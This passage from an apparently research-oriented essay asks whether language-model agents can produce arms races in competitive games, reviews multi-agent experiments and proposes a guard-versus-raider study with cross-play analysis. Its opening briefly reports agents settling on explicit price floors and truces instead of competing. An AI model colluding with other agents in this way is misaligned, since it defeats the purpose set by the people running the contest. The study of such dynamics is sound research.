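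The explicit price floors are hard to read any other way, though. These agents adapted to one another well enough to see that the best reply was to stop competing. The truces in Anthropic's contest over a shared backend had a similar effect. A short succession of strategies can therefore mean either that agents failed to adapt or that the game let them stop competing, which hide-and-seek does not.

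Without such a way out, similar agents can escalate until nobody gains. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Those with no other means of coordinating soon flooded it with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. If only one agent had slowed down, it would presumably have fared even worse, so this may have been a terrible equilibrium.

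### Lessons that no longer fit

Agents that rely on written memory can forget things, but they can also remember the wrong thing. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Players can then pay one token to take three away from another player.

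Some groups first played a curriculum of three shorter games: a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player one, and a three-round public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the record, and the experimenters added them to the next prompt. These groups earned 153.6 tokens on average, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups without the curriculum. One agent defected in the first round, reasoning that the earlier games had shown mutual defection to be the likely outcome. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62% of the reasoning they coded.

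The lessons lowered the payoffs, not the games themselves. Groups that played the same series but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1 tokens, and pessimistic reasoning fell below 5%. It is less clear how the lessons had this effect. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0.0% with both kinds of lesson, so the gap of almost 100 tokens may come from punishment rather than lost cooperation.

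They also acknowledge that their curriculum began with very short games in which defecting is the right choice, and that another order might have taught something better. But an arms race could easily produce the same mistake. An agent writes a lesson that is correct for its current opponent, and the lesson becomes outdated when opponents change. Once every agent defects or defends regardless of what its opponent does, none of them tries the move that would show the lesson is outdated.

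The same researchers tested communication in a four-player stag hunt. One word of discussion beforehand raised cooperation in mixed groups of models from zero to 48.3%. In the public goods game, talking raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because other agents exploited and punished those who announced good intentions. Agents that can talk don't necessarily reach the kind of agreement that ended the competition between Anthropic's sellers.

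### Memory that has to be rewritten

Agents can keep information alive for far longer than any single record lasts. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles. The agents had no memory from one cycle to the next, and almost no instructions beyond being curious and creative. They could send messages and write to a shared text store, in which letters and digits became corrupted with age. For text that is $a$ cycles old, the probability of corruption is

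$$p(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(a-10)}}.$$

This is 3% after three cycles, 50% after ten and 95% after just under sixteen, at which point the system deletes the text.

Even so, some terms the agents invented stayed in regular use for 20 cycles or more, and a few names lasted for nearly the whole run. The agents preserved them by rereading, summarising and rewriting the text, which reset its age to zero. Some groups kept adding to a few large entries, while others wrote new entries each cycle and read them in the next. Two groups often never read the contents of entries and put much of their creative effort into the names, which don't decay until the entry disappears.

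Jones and Hauert ran only ten groups, all with decay, so they can't tell whether decay caused this behaviour. The agents also had no opponent, and a name can survive without being useful. In a contest, a defence would survive in such a store only if some agent copied it at least once every fifteen cycles or so. A defence against a trick that nobody has used for twenty rounds looks useless, so agents are likely to drop it, perhaps just before the trick returns.

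### How many rounds fit into a context window

An agent that kept the complete transcript would avoid this problem until it ran out of room. Amplifying, a site that lists coding models and their prices, gives a context window of 1.05 million tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol and one million for Mistral Large 4. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, the instructions and the model's own reasoning need 50,000 of them, and the transcript of one game takes 2,000, or roughly 1,500 English words. With $g$ games per round, the number of rounds that fit is

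$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000-50{,}000}{2{,}000\,g},$$

rounded down. The results are:

| What the agent keeps from each round | Tokens per round | Rounds that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One game in full | 2,000 | 475 |
| 20 games in full | 40,000 | 23 |
| 1,000 games in full, the usual number in CodeClash | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| A 500-token summary | 500 | 1,900 |

Tens of rounds therefore fit in the context window if each round is small. But if a round has enough games to tell skill from luck, the agent has to summarise its logs, sample them or search them with a program.

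A summary saves room by leaving out order and exceptions. If a hider alternates between the cellar and the attic for 20 games, a seeker with the transcript can see the pattern and find the hider every time. A seeker with only the summary "cellar 10, attic 10" will find the hider about half the time, even though the summary is accurate.

Repeated summarising makes this worse. If each rewriting has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, it has a 31% chance of surviving 23 rewritings and an 8% chance of surviving 50. The losses may also be systematic. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* describes how small biases can add up as models pass a text along a chain, shifting it towards content the models favour. An agent's notes on an unusual opponent could shift in this way towards a description of a typical one.

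More capacity usually helps, but it isn't enough by itself. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), a paper on how agents develop a shared language, channel capacity did not predict whether the agents would coordinate. Whether past interactions turned into stable conventions depended on how the agents' memory was designed.

### How far the succession has run

CodeClash allows a rough count of how often one player replaced another as the leader in one arena. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time, or about two and a half times over the 14 transitions in a 15-round tournament. If the winners had been chosen at random, the lead would have changed seven times on average. In six-player tournaments, the lead changed in 48.4% of transitions, but random winners would give 83%, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily indicate a more active arms race.

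The lead changed two or three times in the two-player games. Even if every change marked a new strategy that beat the old one, that would be fewer steps than the five in hide-and-seek, and some of the changes were surely luck. But counting lead changes misses counter-strategies that narrowed a gap without closing it, and a weaker player may have produced several of those.

The Core War lineages of Kumar and colleagues kept improving for longer with a selection loop, but they also contained cycles and slowly converged on similar behaviour. Over tens of rounds, frozen models have shown improvement, a few reversals and, where the game allows it, a quick agreement to stop. None of these experiments has documented five distinct strategies in a row, each countering the one before. They do not show that such a run is impossible, however, since CodeClash stopped after 15 rounds and its models date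 from 2025.

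## An experiment that could decide the question

*AgentGarten*, the replay of hide-and-seek with pretrained models, comes closest to a direct test. One hider plays one seeker, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in both roles. The hider prepares the arena, then the seeker takes over. Both act by writing short Python programs. Both start with an empty playbook and add files to it after every round of five games, one lesson per file. The hiders had built a shelter by round 4, and the seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within 50 games. One seeker whose jump fell short moved the ramp closer and tried again.

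But *AgentGarten* describes a single run of the game, gives no win rates and reports no hider that learned to deal with ramps. It also has no control to separate adaptation to an opponent from improvement through practice, and practice alone can produce large gains. In four other worlds, all without opponents, agents used the same procedure for four rounds of one game each. In one, two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds. In another, a wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100, though such uneven scores also show that one game per round is weak evidence of skill.

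Other attempts are further from such an experiment. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), one language model per team assigns roles and targets to all its agents. That tests how well a model plans within a game, not how it revises its strategy over many games. The hider in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* sees the history of earlier rounds, but it has no objects to use and its opponent follows a fixed rule. In the pursuit game of Dharna and colleagues, both sides revise their programs, but they have no objects to use either.

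### A game nobody has written about

A fuller test would put two guards and two raiders on a simulated floor with walls, twelve movable objects and a beacon. Each game would last 240 steps. During the first 96, only the guards can move and neither team scores. At each later step, the raiders earn +1 if one of them is touching the beacon and −1 if not, and the guards earn the opposite, so neither team can gain from a truce. A team wins if its total is positive.

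The objects come in six kinds with random letters for names, as in *Lomekwi*. When two objects touch, their kinds determine whether they stick together, swap places, slide apart until they hit something, let agents walk through them, or do nothing. Six kinds make 21 pairs (counting a kind with itself), and a program picks one of the five effects for each pair at random. This gives $5^{21}$, or about 480 trillion, sets of rules, so the training data can't contain advice on the set a run uses. A model can still recall that barricades keep people out, but it has to find out what makes a barricade under that run's rules.

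Many of these rule sets will be too limited to support an arms race, so failing to produce one in those games wouldn't show that language-model agents are incapable of it. Researchers should first train reinforcement-learning agents on many rule sets and keep 20 in which those agents change strategy at least five times, as they did in hide-and-seek. Because this selection favours reinforcement learning, its results show which changes of strategy a game allows but aren't a fair basis for comparing learning speed.

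The training takes much less computing time than it did in 2019. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek to run at over 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, simulating the 380 million episodes that preceded box surfing would take about 13 hours, not counting the weight updates.

### What each team may remember

The same frozen model plays both teams for 50 rounds. At the start of each round it writes a program for each team, without seeing the other team's program or memory. The two programs then play nine games. What carries over to the next round depends on the condition:

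- With a transcript, the model rereads the logs of all earlier games but none of its old programs. If a log takes 2,000 tokens, it has 882,000 tokens to read by round 50, which just fits into a context window of a million.
- With written memory, it sees the latest nine logs and up to 5,000 tokens of its own notes.
- With a selection loop, it gets the rules and one surviving program to modify, but no logs. It writes 20 versions per round, and the loop plays each of them 100 times against the other team's current and earlier programs. The best version plays the round.

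The selection loop has an unfair advantage over the other two conditions, because it starts with twenty times as many programs. An extra written-memory condition removes this advantage. There the model also writes 20 programs per round, but it has to choose one by judgement, without playing any of them. Over 50 rounds, the budgets per team are roughly:

| Condition | Programs written | Games played | Tokens read |
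|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50 | 450 | 22 million |
| Written memory | 50 | 450 | 1.1 million |
| Written memory, 20 drafts | 1,000 | 450 | 23 million |
| Selection loop | 1,000 | 100,450 | 10 million |

(The loop's figure is based on an assumed 10,000 tokens read for each version.) No setting makes all three budgets equal, so researchers should publish all three and compare conditions that match on at least one. The selection loop and the 20-draft condition produce the same number of programs, and the model reads fewer tokens in the loop. If the loop still does much better, testing is the likely reason.

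Each condition also needs two controls. In one, the experimenters erase the memory before every round, so any succession that remains comes from the model's tendency to write different programs at different times. In the other, one team revises for 50 rounds while its opponent keeps the program from round 1.

One more condition would test the view that the ability to adapt must be trained into a model. Researchers would use weight updates to train a copy of an open model against varied opponents in other two-team games, then freeze its weights. The original and the trained copy would both play the new game with transcripts and with notes.

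### Matches between rounds

Because both teams change at once, the experiment needs matches between programs from different rounds. The method comes from the study of co-evolution, in which two populations of programs evolve against each other. Cliff and Miller described it in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), using pursuers and evaders they had evolved. They saved the best individual of every generation and later played it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Such matches are now often called cross-play.

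In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon describe how later researchers refined the method. Nolfi and Floreano's Master Tournament plays every generation's champion against every opposing champion, earlier or later, so the results fill a square table instead of a triangle. Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth generation out of 500, which cut the number of matches to a hundredth and made the long-term pattern easier to see. The proposed experiment could use rounds 1 to 10 and then every fourth round up to 50, giving 20 programs per team.

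Three invented tables, with only four rounds each, show what to look for. Every figure is the percentage of games that the guards win. In a progressive arms race, it might look like this:

| | Raiders, round 10 | Raiders, round 20 | Raiders, round 30 | Raiders, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, round 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Guards, round 20 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Guards, round 30 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
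| Guards, round 40 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

In a cycle:

| | Raiders, round 10 | Raiders, round 20 | Raiders, round 30 | Raiders, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, round 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Guards, round 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Guards, round 30 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Guards, round 40 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

And in drift, where programs change without getting better at anything in particular:

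| | Raiders, round 10 | Raiders, round 20 | Raiders, round 30 | Raiders, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, round 10 | 55 | 35 | 60 | 45 |
| Guards, round 20 | 40 | 60 | 65 | 45 |
| Guards, round 30 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Guards, round 40 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 55 |

In both the arms race and the cycle, contemporaries always split their games evenly, so a chart of those results over time would be flat. In both, the guards also beat the previous raiders every time. The two differ only in the results against older opponents. In the arms race, guards win 70%, 80% and 90% of games against raiders from ten, twenty and thirty rounds earlier. In the cycle, they win 80%, 20% and 50%, and the guards of round 40 have the same results as those of round 10. In drift, the averages are 50%, 53% and 45%, so an opponent's age makes hardly any difference.

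Real tables are seldom this clear. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) reviews 22 published charts of cross-play. Eight showed steady progress, four showed no progress, and ten were an irregular patchwork. None had the regular stripes that a perfect cycle produces. To find out where the patchwork comes from, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players. When each player was a set of three probabilities, one per move, the populations cycled regularly and produced stripes. When the players were small programs that reacted to the opponent's moves, the populations still cycled, but at uneven intervals, which produced a patchwork. Cartlidge and Bullock then removed selection, so that the programs changed at random, and they got a patchwork again.

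A record of who played what and when distinguished the cycling programs from the drifting ones. In the cycling run, whenever the best player of one population mostly played rock, the best player of the other went on to play paper. In the random run, knowing one population's strategy didn't help to predict the other's. The proposed experiment needs the same kind of record, with the runs with erased memory as the baseline.

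Guards that merely become better programmers will also beat old raiders, so a table that looks like an arms race doesn't prove that the teams adapted to each other. To check, researchers can match the guards from the fixed-opponent control against the raiders of round 50 and compare their results with those of the guards that adapted against those raiders throughout the experiment.

Agents can make real progress against the opponents they have faced and still do poorly against new ones. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current, ancient and new competitors, and wrote that experiments up to then had found no long-term progress against new ones. Most often, populations kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. Miconi and Channon describe a related warning from Nolfi and Floreano that populations evolved against an archive of old opponents beat their ancestors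 more reliably, but in some circumstances lost to populations evolved without one. The table for a single run can't show how agents do against opponents from outside that run, but because every condition uses the same 20 rule sets, researchers can also match the final guards of one condition against the final raiders of another, or against the reinforcement-learning agents.

### How many games and how many runs

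Suppose the old guards win 50% of games against some raiders and the new guards win 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, each cell needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times 0.4+0.5\times 0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 385$$

games. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. (Comparing one cell with exactly 50% would take only about 194 games, but equally good guards and raiders needn't win half each in a game with unequal roles.) A table of 20 by 20 has 400 cells, so it takes 154,000 games. At 385 games a win rate is accurate to about five percentage points either way, which means that the spread from 35% to 65% in the drift table would reflect real differences between programs.

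This takes little compute for saved programs. The games total 37 million steps, which would take about 20 seconds at the speed Shacklett and colleagues reached. Programs written by a language model will probably run far more slowly, but even at a thousandth of that speed, filling in the table would take about five and a half hours.

If the model itself chose every move, with 20 decisions per team in each game and 10,000 tokens to read per decision, a game would use 400,000 tokens and the whole table 62 billion. That is over 300 times as much as the 450 games of the contest. The model therefore writes programs in all the main conditions, with the drawback that a program can't stop in the middle of a game to reason about why a box just moved. A smaller version with the model choosing moves would still be worth running. A 4 by 4 table would take 6,160 games and about 2.5 billion tokens.

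More games don't make up for having few runs. A table of 154,000 games from one run describes that run very precisely, but the next run may go differently. Baker and colleagues plot three training runs of their main experiment. If the averages of two conditions differ by one between-run standard deviation, about 17 runs of each condition are needed for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference, so one run of each condition on each of the 20 rule sets is about enough. Even if none of 20 runs produces an arms race, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

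### Recognising a new strategy

People also have to judge which strategies are new, and those who hope for an arms race will tend to find one. Two coders should therefore watch the recordings in random order, without knowing the round or condition or seeing the model's notes. They independently group the recordings by strategy, and a strategy counts as new only if both coders put it in a group with no recordings from earlier rounds.

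The coders can use simple statistics to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues measured how far boxes and ramps moved and counted how many the agents locked, separately for the preparation phase and the whole game. When agents built forts, they moved and locked boxes more during preparation, and when they used ramps, they moved ramps more afterwards. Box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement. A program that flagged only large changes would have missed it, so the coders also need some recordings from periods when the statistics barely change.

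To distinguish discovery from recall, the experimenters ask the model to list 200 possible strategies before round 1, when it has read only the rules. A strategy on that list doesn't count as a discovery, even if it later wins.

A new strategy must also win at least ten percentage points more often than the team's previous one against the opponent's current program. With 20 sampled rounds, the two teams make 38 steps in total, and at the 5% level about one of these will look like an improvement by chance. Repeating the comparison with another 385 games per cell removes nearly all such cases, but it also misses about a third of real ten-point improvements.

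### What each view predicts

Researchers should decide before the first game what counts as an arms race. A reasonable criterion is that, within a run, the teams together produce at least five new strategies that work, and the final programs remain competitive against the opponents of earlier rounds. Miconi and Channon show how to find failures of the second condition in the table, by looking for cases where a newer program loses to an opponent that its predecessor beat.

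A condition passes if at least 10 of its 20 runs contain an arms race, compared with no more than 3 of 20 in each control. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The three views then predict:

| View | Transcript or notes | Selection loop | Transcript or notes, after training against opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the history is enough | pass | pass | pass |
| A frozen model needs a selection loop | fail | pass | fail |
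| Adaptation must be trained in | fail | either | pass |

The 20-draft condition matters most for the second view. If the model can pick the right program out of 20 without playing any of them, it needs more attempts but not the selection loop. If the selection loop and the trained model both pass, the second and third views are each partly right, because testing and training would each be a way to get an arms race from frozen weights.

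Some results would support none of the views. If the runs with erased memory pass as often as the others, the criterion is too weak, because the model can meet it through chance variation. If the fixed-opponent runs pass as often, the game rewards practice so heavily that opponents hardly matter. If only the reinforcement-learning agents produce arms races, then at least this model can't produce them in 50 rounds with any of these memories. A longer run might change that, since reinforcement learning would also have failed in hide-and-seek if Baker and colleagues had stopped after 20 million episodes.
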